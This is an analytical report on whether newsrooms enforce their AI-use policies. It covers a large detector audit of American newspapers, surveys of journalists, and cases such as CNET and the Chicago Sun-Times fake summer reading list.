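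Review is also under strain as a check on accuracy. For the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries in 2026. The former head of responsible AI at Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, told her that the middle managers who would have to oversee AI were already overloaded. At Scroll, an Indian news site, staff grew so tired of checking AI output that the company limited how much they have to review. Sharma also cites three experiments with 1,372 participants, in which people adopted AI answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, and became more confident as they did so. Tired editors reviewing fluent AI drafts are in a similar position, though their job gives them more reason to be suspicious.

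A newsroom could instead keep an internal register of AI use, which Kaffee and colleagues argue would let it check afterwards which AI system had contributed to which article. Of the ten policies they read, only the *Financial Times*'s mentions such a register. In the larger study, two of the 52 policies name a register entry as a way to disclose AI use.

The *Financial Times* promises less than this for its register. Its editor, Roula Khalaf, wrote in 2023 that the paper would record all newsroom experiments in the register, which would not necessarily include a reporter's private use of a chatbot on an ordinary story. Lohn and Simon interviewed 12 managers and specialists there in 2025. They quote Khalaf's promise, but the main enforcement process they describe is a set of panels that decide whether to approve a proposed use of AI and how to disclose it.

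Panels like these work well for projects that need a budget and a team of engineers, because someone has to ask for permission. They do little about individual habits. Many staff may not have read the detailed guidance either. An internal communications manager at the *Financial Times* guessed that no more than a couple of hundred of its 3,500 employees had read its framework for responsible AI use. (Lohn was the paper's product director for AI, and the company could review the final draft to protect sensitive information, so this unflattering guess is more believable than the praise.)

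AI detectors could look for breaches directly, but policies seldom mention them. The editor-in-chief of the Media Trust Group in Nigeria told Sharma that he was considering using them to discourage young reporters from relying too much on AI. Kaffee and colleagues list unenforceable guidelines as a risk for any organization that adopts AI, and in 2025 they said flatly that organizations cannot detect undisclosed AI text. That is too sweeping, because a detector's estimate can give an editor a reason to question the reporter. But a policy would have to specify what happens when the detector flags a story and the reporter denies using AI.

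Rules about public behavior are easier to enforce, since an editor can read a reporter's tweets. One study in CNTI's review, of nearly 186,000 tweets by journalists, found that they generally followed their employer's social media policy even when it restricted what they could say. This suggests that journalists are willing to obey newsroom rules, which is encouraging for AI policies, but some of that obedience may have come from knowing that their editors could see the tweets.

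### Controls built into the tools

Some newsrooms have begun to build their rules into the software that journalists use, so compliance is the default and does not depend on anyone remembering a written policy.

The *Financial Times* marks AI features in its publishing system with a "sparkle" symbol and reminds users that the output may contain invented material. It has also worked on highlighting the passages most likely to contain errors. *La Silla Rota*, a Mexican news organization, built a simple chatbot that answers journalists' questions about when they may use AI. The chatbot at least helps reporters who are willing to comply but unsure how.

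Some newsrooms also test their AI tools. Factchequeado, which checks facts for Spanish speakers in the United States, negotiated regular automated testing with the company that built its chatbot, and does its own evaluation every two weeks. At Reuters, a committee chaired by the editor-in-chief meets every month to test tools against the agency's standards before approving them. Reuters can also shut a tool down if something goes wrong, its head of product told CJR.

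Checking many texts together can also reveal faults that no editor would notice in one. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, gave the Reuters Institute the example of a translation tool that uses male pronouns too often, which can be detected across 10,000 articles. In principle, a newsroom could audit its own archive for unlabeled AI text in the same way.

Scroll is trying a system, developed by its head of AI, Sannuta Raghu, that attaches data to each sentence of a story, recording where it came from and who said it. If a newsroom's software also recorded which sentences came from an AI tool, an editor would no longer need to ask whether AI was used. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, is considering making the idea a common standard.

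Technology companies already enforce some disclosure through their contracts. When the *Financial Times* used Google Translate, Google required a specific logo at the start of the text and a paragraph in capital letters at the end, according to one of Lohn and Simon's interviewees. Those requirements are far more precise than the 39 policies that call for disclosure without explaining how. Organizations seem able to write exact rules about labels when they care about the result.

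All these controls cover only the tools the newsroom provides. Claudia Báez, a consultant who works with Latin American newsrooms, writes in CNTI's review that journalists there often use personal AI accounts, sometimes free ones, without oversight. The town council reporter could paste a draft from her own phone into the publishing system, which would treat it as her typing. A good approved tool may reduce the temptation to do this, and a strict ban without one probably increases it.

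Owners can also change built-in controls. The *Financial Times* has put AI-generated bullet points at the top of some articles. Lohn and Simon state in one place that no journalist reviews these summaries before publication and in another that the summaries have human review. One manager told them that the newspaper was, "for the first time", taking the human out of the loop for a feature and would let readers know. This decision is open and perhaps reasonable, but it shows that management can drop human review, the safeguard that policies most often promise.

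### Is the wording loose on purpose?

Editors who prefer general wording reasonably argue that precise rules go out of date. Tav Klitgaard, chief executive of the Danish news company Zetland, told CJR that principles should last longer than lists of dos and don'ts. He said of Zetland's own policy, "I doubt anyone ever looks at it", and he trusts instead in conversations about what the ordinary ethics of journalism require. An editorial manager at the *Financial Times* likewise wondered when AI would become just another tool that needs no label.

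In August 2023 the Associated Press barred staff from using AI to create publishable text or images, according to Fortune (2023). Less than three years later, by July 2026, its journalists could use AI to help with headlines and story summaries, which are publishable text.

General principles can also change a decision. Producers at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation considered using AI to recreate the voice of Rolf Harris, an entertainer convicted of sexual offenses, to read his letters in a documentary. They discussed whether this might mislead viewers and how that would affect trust, then used real recordings instead. This is the broadcaster's own account, given to CJR by its standards editor, and the producers may have preferred the recordings for other reasons. Still, they proposed using AI and decided against it after an ethical discussion, which is rarer in the evidence on codes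 than one might expect.

That discussion took place because the producers brought the idea to colleagues. A reporter who uses a chatbot alone does not start such a discussion, and a generally worded policy gives her little reason to.

The speed of change also doesn't explain why so few policies deal with enforcement. A list of permitted tasks may need rewriting every few months, but a newsroom can keep the same rules about which editor must approve an exception, whether staff must record AI use, and what happens if they conceal it. It could keep its principles broad and still make these enforcement rules exact.

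A publisher could also set a date for revising the rest of its AI policy. *The Wall Street Journal* aims to review its guidelines every six months or after a big technological change, and Coda Story also has a six-month interval. But a publisher that revises often may relax each rule once it becomes inconvenient, in which case the policy does not constrain it. Readers could check for this if publishers kept every old version online with the reason for each change.

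Some newsrooms with vague public policies may have stricter internal ones. Anika Collier Navaroli, who directs a center for journalism ethics at Columbia University, told CJR that newsrooms often need a public policy for readers and more detailed rules for staff. Of the 52 policies that Becker and colleagues studied, 18 were for internal use only. Detailed internal rules may guide journalists well, but readers cannot complain about breaches of rules they have never seen, so the newsroom has to check its own compliance.

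## Do newsrooms follow their AI policies?

Nobody has shown whether newsrooms follow their AI policies, although researchers have a fair idea of how much AI-written text American newspapers publish. In the summer of 2025, about one in eleven online articles contained some, and almost none of those articles were labeled. But most of the papers that published them had no public AI policy that they could have violated.

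### An audit of 186,507 articles

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study of newspapers' AI use, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They started with 6,175 American newspaper websites and kept the 1,528 that had a working news feed. Between June 15 and September 15, 2025, they visited each feed about twice a week and downloaded up to 50 recent articles each time.

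Russell and colleagues ran all 186,507 articles through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram cuts a text into segments, scores each one and labels the whole text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. It labeled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, a total of 17,059 articles (9.1%). They also tested opinion pieces from three national papers, *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*.

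| Articles from June to September 2025 | Share that Pangram flagged |
|---|---|
| All news feeds | 9.1% |
| Papers with a print circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| Papers with a print circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Articles in English | 8.0% |
| Articles in other languages, mostly Spanish | 31.0% |
| Opinion pieces in the three national papers | 4.6% |
| News articles in the same three papers | 0.7% |

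Scores also varied widely by subject, from a high of about 28% for weather stories to a low of about 4% for stories about war and conflict. One newspaper chain used AI for most of its weather reports and told readers so, a kind of use that most policies would allow.

Only 1,453 of the 34,608 writers in the sample had at least one article flagged as containing AI text. Russell and colleagues looked more closely at ten reporters, nearly all with long careers, who each had at least three flagged articles. They collected 20,132 of these reporters' articles, going back to before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Pangram flagged almost none of the early ones, 16% of those from 2023 and 40% of those from 2025. In 2025, it flagged 519 of the heaviest user's 576 articles and three of the lightest user's 130. None of the ten told readers about using AI or replied to the researchers' emails.

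### How many of the flags are wrong?

If Pangram wrongly flagged 0.1% of human-written articles, at most 187 of the 17,059 flags in this sample would be false. That is about 1%, so the reported rate would hardly change.

Two tests suggest that the error rate is about that low. Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram separately and measured a false positive rate of 0.08%. Russell and colleagues also ran it on 5,029 opinion pieces that the three national papers had published before December 2022, when almost nobody was writing op-eds with a chatbot, and it flagged five (0.1%). For false positives to make up even half of the flags in the audit, Pangram would have to flag nearly 5% of human-written articles, more than forty times the rate in either test.

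Bradley Emi and Max Spero, who co-wrote the study, founded the company that sells the detector, Pangram, and they gain if publishers believe that undisclosed AI text is common. The check on old opinion pieces is reassuring because anyone with access to the archives can repeat it. It is less reassuring about small-town papers, whose formulaic weather and sports reports could look more like AI than op-eds do. But Pangram also correctly classified the ten reporters' work in local papers from before ChatGPT as human.

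The same error rate matters much more where AI use is rare. On the news pages of the three national papers, Pangram flagged about seven articles in every thousand. If it wrongly flags one in every thousand human-written articles, about one in seven of those flags is wrong. An editor who confronted every reporter with a flagged story would wrongly accuse some of them.

Detectors also give conflicting results. Russell and colleagues ran 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated through another detector, GPTZero, which classified 108 of them as human-written. They attribute the difference to how the two programs treat mixed text. Even if Pangram were wrong about the same share of all its flags, the overall rate would still be about 7%, but a reporter whose job depended on one flag would want to know the other detector's result.

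Pangram has since improved, according to its maker. *Interpreting Pangram* (Ronacher, 2026) gives the company's newer error rates as 0.0041% for false alarms and 0.34% for missed AI text. At that false-alarm rate, the audit would contain about eight false alarms.

Even a correct flag is little evidence of what the reporter did. Ronacher, a software developer, points out that Pangram often scores posts as 100% AI when people used a chatbot as a writing assistant and don't feel that AI wrote them. A reporter might have asked a chatbot to write a story from a press release, or she might have reported and drafted it herself and then asked the chatbot to tidy her prose. Many newsrooms would treat the first as a serious breach and the second as acceptable editing. Russell and colleagues say they can't tell which happened in articles with the mixed label, and they draw no conclusions about the conduct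 of any reporter or newspaper.

### Missing rules and broken rules

Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed AI use. (In the abstract of their 2026 conference version, they report a smaller check, with five disclosures in 100 articles.) They also searched each newspaper's website for an AI policy. Twelve newspapers had a policy that allowed AI, two had a policy that banned it, and 186 had no public policy.

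The 186 newspapers had no public rule against publishing unlabeled AI stories, so the finding that 193 of 200 articles did not disclose AI does not measure compliance. Whether publishing unlabeled stories is unfair to readers is a reasonable question, but it is separate from whether policies work.

Only the 14 papers with a policy could show whether newsrooms follow their rules. Russell and colleagues don't report how many of the seven disclosures came from these papers, but the totals give a range. If all 12 policies that allow AI also require a label, between five and 12 articles lacked a required one, depending on how many of the disclosures came from those 12 papers. Adding the two articles from papers that ban AI gives between seven and 14 apparent breaches among the 200 articles. One of the two papers with a ban warns staff that an editor can fire them for using AI to produce content.

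Fourteen newspapers are far too few to support a general conclusion. The sample also includes only newspapers with at least one flagged article, so it leaves out newsrooms where a policy may have kept AI text out completely. Some of the 186 newspapers probably have internal rules too, and outsiders couldn't tell if a reporter had broken them.

#### Did anyone check the text?

The audit's findings on human review are more worrying than those on missing labels. Russell and colleagues checked the facts in 100 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated and 100 that it had labeled human-written. They found at least one false or invented claim in 41 of the AI articles and five of the human ones. Typical errors were wrong statistics, wrong dates and invented quotations. One article about a newspaper's own history gave its print schedule as five days a week instead of two, a mistake that anyone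 in that newsroom could have caught.

The gap is too wide to be chance, but AI may not be the only cause. Newspapers that publish articles written entirely by AI probably have fewer editors, so their human-written stories may contain more errors too. A fairer comparison would take both kinds of article from the same newspapers. The 100 AI articles also exclude mixed articles, where a person wrote at least part of the text. Those make up 43% of all flags. If the checkers knew which label each article had, they may have checked the AI ones more closely.

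Even if the true figure were half as high, it would be hard to believe that anyone had carefully reviewed most of these articles. Few of the papers had a public policy, so this evidence mostly describes newsrooms that have not promised any review. It would be useful to know the error rate at the papers that have promised it.

### Who has a policy, and who knows about it?

The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* is based on a survey of 1,004 British journalists conducted between August and November 2024. Sixty percent said their main outlet had guidelines on at least one of the AI issues in the questionnaire. Forty-four percent knew of guidelines on human oversight, 42% on transparency and 27% on bias. Only 32% said their outlet offered any training on AI.

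A journalist who has never seen her newsroom's policy will report that it doesn't have one. This hardly matters for predicting her conduct, since a policy she doesn't know about can't guide her. But it means the survey can't show how many British newsrooms have policies, or how many journalists are unaware of their newsroom's policy. To find out, researchers would have to ask several people in the same newsroom and compare their answers with the policy itself.

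About 70% of journalists at publicly owned outlets reported guidelines on most of the issues, compared with about 40% at commercial ones. Half of the journalists at outlets in a larger group had access to AI training, compared with 14% at independent outlets. Small independent newsrooms are therefore the least likely to explain the rules to staff.

More than half of the journalists (56%) used AI at work at least once a week. That sounds like more than it is, because the researchers defined AI broadly enough to include rule-based automation, and the most common uses were transcription, translation and checking grammar. Ten percent used AI to generate first drafts of articles at least once a month. Freelancers used AI about as often as staff did, once the researchers allowed for age and gender. (The researchers emailed 18,263 journalists, and probably a little more than one in twenty ended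 up in the sample. Those who replied were older and more often male than British journalists in general.)

Rules were much scarcer in poorer countries. The Thomson Reuters Foundation surveyed 221 journalists in the Global South in late 2024. Magazine Manager's *Tools Without Rules* reports that 81% of them used AI but only 13% had an official policy at work. CNTI thinks the share without a policy has almost certainly changed since.

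Newer surveys show AI use still rising. In Cision's 2026 survey of nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets, a fifth said they didn't use AI, down from a third a year earlier (Abramo, 2026, *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches*). Muck Rack, which sells public relations software, found that 82% used at least one of the AI tools it listed, up from 77% (Magazine Manager, *Tool Of The Trade*). In Australia, Medianet reports a 2026 figure of only 54%. Part of the difference comes from how researchers ask. The Reuters Institute's respondents reported more AI use when they saw a list of specific tasks than when they answered a general question.

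Training seems to be lagging. *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds* (Mayhew, 2026) reports a survey of 448 people in 86 countries, mostly editors and executives, in which 61% said their newsroom offered no formal training in new skills and 57% said it had no AI expert. FT Strategies, one of the two organizations behind the survey, sells advice on AI to publishers, so it has a reason to point out what they lack. The article was also sponsored content. But the respondents were describing their own newsrooms, and executives seldom understate the support they give their staff.

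#### Use without approval

Digiday's *Journalists are using generative AI tools without company oversight, study finds* reports on a survey of journalists from 29 newsrooms around the world. In early 2025, 42.3% of them used AI tools that their employer had not licensed. Only 17% thought this unapproved use, often called "shadow AI", was a challenge for their newsroom. Trint, which ran the survey, sells AI transcription software and wants publishers to buy licenses, so it benefits if the 42.3% figure alarms them.

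Using a tool without a license isn't necessarily a breach of policy. An employee of the news site Business Insider told Digiday that management's guidance consisted of principles rather than specific dos and don'ts. Some colleagues paid for AI tools themselves, and the employee described these as "not approved [tools], but they're not disapproved". If most of the 42.3% would describe their situation this way, the survey found many vague rules but very few breaches.

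The British survey hints that some journalists hide their AI use. Story research ranked fourth among the tasks respondents used AI for themselves, but only eighth among the tasks they had seen it used for at their outlet. The Reuters Institute suggests that some may not feel comfortable telling colleagues about it. If so, editors will underestimate this use, and a policy based on what they see may address the wrong tasks.

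### Do papers with stricter rules publish less AI text?

Large newspapers are more likely to have detailed rules and someone to enforce them, and Pangram flagged far fewer of their articles. Russell and colleagues take this to suggest that large national papers enforce stricter limits on AI than local ones do. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker when one compares papers instead of articles. On average, Pangram flagged 5.0% of a large paper's articles and 8.5% of a small paper's, and the medians were 1.8% and 2.9%. The comparison included only 24 large papers, and Pangram flagged almost a quarter of the articles in one of them. The difference between large and small papers was statistically significant in one of the researchers' two tests but not in the other.

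Most of the AI text at small papers comes from a minority that use it heavily, while many others use little or none. The typical small paper is therefore not very different from the typical large one. Size alone, whether it matters because of rules or money, doesn't explain why small papers differ so much from each other. Ownership is probably part of the reason. Pangram flagged more than 15% of articles at two newspaper groups and less than 1% at two others.

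An earlier study is consistent with the audit. Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Automation*, tested more than 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024 with three detectors and counted an article as AI-written only if at least two flagged it. After ChatGPT's release, the share of opinion pieces counted as AI-written was about ten times as high as before at local papers and nearly nine times as high at student papers. The rise was weaker at major papers. These multiples are unreliable because the earlier shares were very small, so small errors in them would change the multiples a lot, and most of the articles flagged before ChatGPT were presumably false alarms or automated templates. Ansari and colleagues mention editorial oversight, stricter standards and AI policies as possible reasons for the weaker rise at major papers, but they call the effectiveness of policies uncertain.

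Differences in money and staff could also explain the gap between large and small papers. In the University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*, Pangram co-founder Emi says the gap may result from collapsing local news economies. A paper that has laid off its town council reporter may use a chatbot because it would otherwise have no story, and adopting a national daily's AI policy would not replace the reporter.

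#### Staff and guests at the same paper

The opinion pages allow a better comparison, since guest writers and columnists appear in the same papers, under the same management. Pangram flagged opinion pieces 6.4 times as often as news stories in the three national papers. Nearly all of the difference came from guests, such as politicians, executives and scientists. Pangram flagged fewer than 0.5% of the pieces by veteran columnists.

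This is what one would expect if rules constrain people who can lose their jobs for breaking them, but two other explanations fit the result equally well. Columnists make their living from a recognizable style, and many would refuse to use a chatbot with or without a policy. A senator may have somebody on her staff draft her op-ed, and that person has no relationship with the newspaper.

AI text has continued to reach the opinion pages. Over a month in the summer of 2026, the news site Semafor ran 310 guest submissions to the same three papers through Pangram. Ten were at least 80% AI and another 40 were partly AI, together 16% of the total, according to beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026). This share can't be compared directly with the 4.6% from 2025, which included staff columnists.

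*Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, contacted 24 American newspapers, and that none of the editors who replied would accept an op-ed written by AI. Editors who welcome AI op-eds had little reason to reply, so the replies may overstate the opposition. Those who replied mostly objected to submissions that AI had written, not to ones it had helped with, so they might accept the 40 partly AI pieces. Semafor's ten would be harder to defend, unless an editor had knowingly let them through.

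### What comparison would settle it?

Usage rates alone can't show whether a policy works. In 2024 Muck Rack found that 28% of journalists used AI and that nearly 60% of newsrooms had no policy on it, according to MarTech Series' *Muck Rack Survey*. Both AI use and the number of policies have grown since then. Policies may explain some of the growth in use, because a policy that allows certain uses reassures reporters who had been holding back. But it is at least as likely that editors write policies once they notice that their staff are using AI.

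Most policies also permit AI for some tasks, so a newsroom could double its use of AI without violating its policy. For a paper that requires labels, a better measure of compliance than total AI use is the share of its articles that contain unlabeled AI text.

Among newspapers with a flagged article, 7% had a public AI policy. Researchers could easily extend the check of 200 papers by counting how many papers of the same size without a flagged article had one, which nobody has done. If the share were much higher, such as 30% rather than about 7%, it would suggest that policies may help, though more careful editing might also explain the difference. A similar share would suggest that policies have little effect.

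To separate a policy's effect from that of the editors, researchers would need to track the same newspapers before and after they adopt one, alongside similar newspapers that don't. Suppose the share of articles with unlabeled AI text rises from 4% to 5% at newspapers that adopt a policy, and from 4% to 8% over the same period at newspapers of similar size, staffing and ownership without one. The policy has then probably prevented a good deal of unlabeled AI text, even though the share rose after adoption.

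No study seems to have compared a newsroom's articles before and after it adopted an AI policy. Ansari and colleagues compared articles from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Their sample includes a student newspaper that announced a zero-tolerance policy in April 2024, after retracting several articles. But the sample has only 301 opinion pieces from all the student papers for that year, far too few to detect a change at one of them. A newsroom that has just been publicly embarrassed is also likely to be careful for a while, regardless of its new policy.

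The best opportunity for a test would be a newspaper chain that introduces an AI policy at its papers in stages, in random order. Because the papers would share an owner and a business model, the policy would be the main difference between those that had it and those still waiting for it. Chains often introduce new software in stages.

Even in a well-designed experiment, a policy could appear to reduce AI use when reporters were only disguising their AI drafts better. Researchers could check for this by asking staff anonymously, before and after the policy, how often they use AI to draft stories. If detected AI use fell but self-reported use didn't, the policy would have led reporters to hide their AI use better.

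Much of the data for a before-and-after study is already available. In June 2026 the audit team announced on its website, AI News Audit (2025), that it had added articles up to June 12, rescored everything with a newer version of Pangram, and published the news data with the reporters' names replaced by aliases. The announcement doesn't give a new overall rate. Somebody would still have to find out when each newspaper adopted its policy. For public policies, old copies of the newspapers' websites should often show this.

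## What happens when a newsroom's AI policy is broken?

Outsiders rarely learn whether a reporter followed her newsroom's AI rules unless something goes wrong in public. Then an editor usually has to explain what the rule was and what the outlet did about the breach. In most known cases the outlet took down or marked the article, and a few people lost work. Often the person who used AI had not been told the rules, and someone outside the newsroom was usually the one to notice the problem.

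Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, keeps a running list of cases called *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026). By October 2026 it had about thirty, the oldest from January 2023. Many are hoaxes in which an invented author or a fake picture fooled editors. The table covers thirteen outlets from the list whose cases concerned how staff, contributors or suppliers used AI. It uses the outlets' own statements where they made any.

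| Outlet | Rule on AI at the time | Who used AI, and did the rule cover them? | Who noticed | What the outlet did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNET, 2023 | None published | Editors, in a company test | Readers and Futurism | Corrected 41 of 77 articles, paused the tool, wrote a policy |
| *Sports Illustrated*, 2023 | Not stated | A supplier, which denied using AI | Futurism | Removed the articles, dropped the supplier |
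| *Harper's Bazaar* (Netherlands), 2025 | Ban on AI-written articles | Unnamed writer; yes | The author of a book on its list | Corrected the article, took unspecified "measures" |
| *Chicago Sun-Times*, 2025 | Draft only | A supplier's freelancer; no | A book podcaster | Withdrew the section, began reviewing bought-in content |
| *Philadelphia Inquirer*, 2025 | Ban on AI content | The same freelancer; only on paper | The same podcaster | Withdrew the section, promised better vetting |
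| *Politiken*, 2025 | Human check required | Staff; yes | Unclear | Corrected the article, reviewed its guidelines |
| Ars Technica, 2026 | Ban, except for labeled demonstrations | Staff reporter; yes | The man it misquoted | Retracted the article, dismissed the reporter, added a rule |
| Crikey, 2026 | Ban | Contributor; yes, but without having received it | Unclear | Removed the articles |
| *Berlingske*, 2026 | Ban on producing articles with AI | Staff journalist; yes | Unclear | Removed a section, suspended the journalist |
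| *Sydney Morning Herald*, 2026 | Ban on AI-written stories | Guest academic; yes, according to the paper | Unclear | Removed the article |
| *Marie Claire Australia*, 2026 | Help with wording allowed | Staff reporter; yes | Unclear | Removed the article, denied any breach |
| *Financial Times*, 2026 | Ban on AI in writing | Guest professor; yes, according to the paper | Unclear | Put a note above the article |
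| *The Wall Street Journal*, 2026 | None published for contributors | Guest investor; no | Readers on social media | Defended the article |

Nine of the thirteen outlets had a rule relevant to their case, and eight of those nine said someone had broken it. In seven of the thirteen cases, the disputed text came from someone who was not on the staff. Outsiders were the first to notice the problem in all seven cases where it is clear who noticed first. Three people are known to have lost work or faced suspension, and none was an executive.

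These counts can't be turned into rates. The list contains only cases that became public and that Press Gazette thought important, and most come from English-speaking countries and northern Europe. It leaves out cases where an editor caught a reporter using a chatbot and dealt with it privately, so it understates how often newsrooms catch breaches and how often they punish them.

One pattern in the table is probably real. In seven of the cases, false information, such as invented books, invented quotations or wrong facts, exposed the use of AI or had to be corrected. Until 2026 an accurate AI-written article was unlikely to cause a scandal. But in four of the cases from 2026 (Crikey, the *Herald*, the *Financial Times* and the *Journal*) the complaint was about the use of AI itself. All four involved contributors, several of them prominent people whose opinions attract hostile readers. Those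 readers can now paste an op-ed into an AI detector. A regional reporter's council story is much less likely to be checked this way.

### CNET's 77 articles

CNET, an American technology site, published an explainer on credit card charge-offs in November 2022 under the byline "CNET Money Staff". It published dozens more by mid-January without saying anything further about who wrote them, according to Engadget's *CNET's new guidelines for AI journalism met with union pushback*. An AI system that CNET had built drafted the articles. Futurism broke the story, though CJR credits readers with noticing first.

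After one of the explainers was found to contain serious errors, CNET audited all 77 and corrected 41. Its press office told Vice that it was reviewing the articles because "humans make mistakes, too". Editor-in-chief Connie Guglielmo said that only a small number needed substantial correction and that others had minor faults, such as incomplete company names. Some corrections replaced phrases that were "not entirely original". CNET said that either an editor had not used the plagiarism checker properly or the checker had missed the copying, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*.

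According to Guglielmo, editors outlined each story, then expanded and edited the AI draft. If so, CNET ran an early test of human editing, the safeguard that nearly every newsroom policy now relies on. Editors worked on all 77 articles, and more than half still needed correcting. The software of 2022 made more mistakes than today's, but it also wrote less fluently, which should have made its mistakes easier to spot.

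CNET published an AI policy in June 2023. According to MediaPost's *CNET Issues Guidelines, Saying It Will Not Write Entire Articles With AI*, CNET promised that no story would be written entirely by AI, said none ever had been, and added that "If that changes", it would disclose the change on the same page. The policy still allowed AI to generate explanatory material for a human to check and edit. Engadget pointed out that this sounds nearly identical to what had got CNET into trouble.

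CNET had no published AI policy to break when it ran its test. Readers benefited afterward, when CNET promised to disclose any text from its AI tool and staff writers rewrote the old articles under their own names. But the people who had decided to run the test also set the new rule, which left them free to run a similar test.

### The summer reading list

On Thursday, May 15, 2025, the *Philadelphia Inquirer* distributed a 56-page supplement called "Heat Index". The *Chicago Sun-Times* ran a 64-page version that Sunday. The supplement's book list recommended *Tidewater* by Isabel Allende and *The Last Algorithm* by Andy Weir, neither of which exists. More than half of the books on the list were fake, according to Fortune (2025). An article on hammocks quoted a professor of leisure studies whose research nobody could find.

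Both papers had bought the supplement from King Features, a syndicate owned by the magazine company Hearst. King Features had hired a freelancer, Marco Buscaglia, who used AI to compile the list and didn't check it. He told the tech site 404 Media that the fault was entirely his.

King Features said it had a strict policy against creating content with AI that applied to freelancers. The *Inquirer* had a ban too, and its editor called the supplement a serious breach, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025). The *Sun-Times* had only a draft policy, which its owner had circulated to staff earlier that year. Both papers printed the same invented books within four days of each other. The *Inquirer*'s policy made no difference because its newsroom had no part in editing or producing the supplement.

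King Features relied on its freelancer, who relied on the chatbot, and nobody at the *Sun-Times* read the insert before publication either. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* reports that the circulation department had made the deal with King Features to save money. A spokesman for the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, told 404 Media in *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that the company had never reviewed these inserts because it assumed a newspaper publisher would have edited them.

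The supplement had been out in Philadelphia for four days when a book podcaster known as Tina posted a photograph of the Chicago list on Monday evening. One of her followers reposted it early on Tuesday. An executive emailed Melissa Bell, Chicago Public Media's chief executive, at 8:44 that morning, and Bell at first thought the photograph was an AI-generated joke.

King Features dropped Buscaglia. *Sun-Times in AI flap* (Miller, 2025) reports that the *Sun-Times* did not charge subscribers for the edition and changed its rules to require a label on licensed content showing its source. A new standards team and newsroom editors must also review that content. This is a better remedy than a ban on AI would have been, because it requires a particular person to read the pages, and anyone who had looked up two or three of the books would have found the problem.

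Bell also published a long apology that listed five human mistakes, including her own. When she took over in 2024, she had approved the inserts without looking into them closely. Telander quotes her reasoning, "Let's not sacrifice any revenue", in *What the Sun-Times' AI blunder says about the future of journalism*. A former *Sun-Times* columnist, he found the admission stunning. He had left in a round of buyouts that removed almost one in five employees shortly before the supplement appeared. He is hardly neutral, but he quotes Bell directly. The new review depends on editors having time to do it, and the paper now has fewer editors.

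*Sports Illustrated* had a similar case in 2023, when Futurism found product reviews on its site credited to invented authors with AI-generated portraits. Its publisher, the Arena Group, blamed a supplier, AdVon Commerce, which said that humans had written everything and that it ran anti-AI software on all its content. The publisher ended the partnership. Other newspapers then had eighteen months to check their own suppliers' assurances.

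### Contributors who had not seen the rules

The Australian news site Crikey already had a ban on AI when its associate editor, Cam Wilson, discussed the subject in a University of Technology Sydney podcast (UTS, 2024). Its code of conduct applies to contributors as well as staff, and Crikey lists further training, formal performance management and termination as possible penalties. On paper, this is better than most newsroom policies.

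In 2026 Crikey took down a series of articles because their writer had used ChatGPT in editing them. Crikey had never sent the writer its rules, so its code had no chance of preventing the breach and could only justify removing the articles. *The Saturday Paper*, whose publisher also bars using AI to produce journalism, was more lenient with the same writer. It kept an article online with a note that the author had made limited use of ChatGPT for research and as a thesaurus.

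A newsroom could easily send its rules out with every commission. It can also ask contributors whether and how they used AI. Quanta Magazine's *AI Editorial Policy* asks them to tell their editors about any use of generative AI, which at least makes it dishonest to say nothing. Contributors who aren't asked can sincerely believe they have done nothing wrong.

Cath Ellis, who studies academic integrity at Western Sydney University, seems to have believed this when she wrote an opinion piece for the *Sydney Morning Herald* in June 2026. She gave Microsoft's Copilot 40,000 words of her own writing and based her drafts on its summary. She said the article was written "with" AI and not "by" it, and her university called her method "sophisticated and appropriate". The *Herald* removed the article. Its executive editor, Luke McIlveen, said the paper's position was clear and that AI "cannot be used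 to write stories for publication". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1512* records that Ellis had not told the paper she used AI, but not whether anyone there had asked.

#### Authors who did not exist

An AI policy doesn't stop a contributor who uses a fake identity. In 2025, *Wired* and Business Insider published articles by "Margaux Blanchard", whose case studies featured people nobody could trace. *Wired* became suspicious when she made an unusual request about payment. The Mississippi Free Press caught an invented columnist when the name on an invoice didn't match the columnist's. Business Insider reviewed its archive and removed 38 first-person essays.

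*Wired* admitted that the Blanchard article did not get a proper fact-check or a second edit from a senior editor, although first-time contributors are generally supposed to get both. The magazine had a suitable rule, though it was not written with AI in mind, and its editors skipped it. In Canada, more than two dozen articles appeared under the name of Daniel Robson, who was apparently an AI-generated persona. The editor-in-chief of *Policy Options*, one of the outlets that published him, blamed "a form of trust cascade", in which each publication took the previous byline as proof that Robson was real.

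Editors changed their own practices after these embarrassments. The *Ottawa Citizen*, which had published Robson three times, now accepts new opinion writers only if they live in the city or often spend time there, and agree to meet a staff journalist and pose for a photo. *Science*, which spent £1,000 on an article by someone impersonating a real freelancer, will make its editors talk to writers by phone or video. The Toronto magazine *The Grind*, which delayed an issue after accepting a batch of apparently AI-written pitches, now checks facts earlier and uses detection software. All of these rules apply to editors, whom the outlet can supervise, and managers can easily check whether editors follow them.

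### Staff who broke the rules

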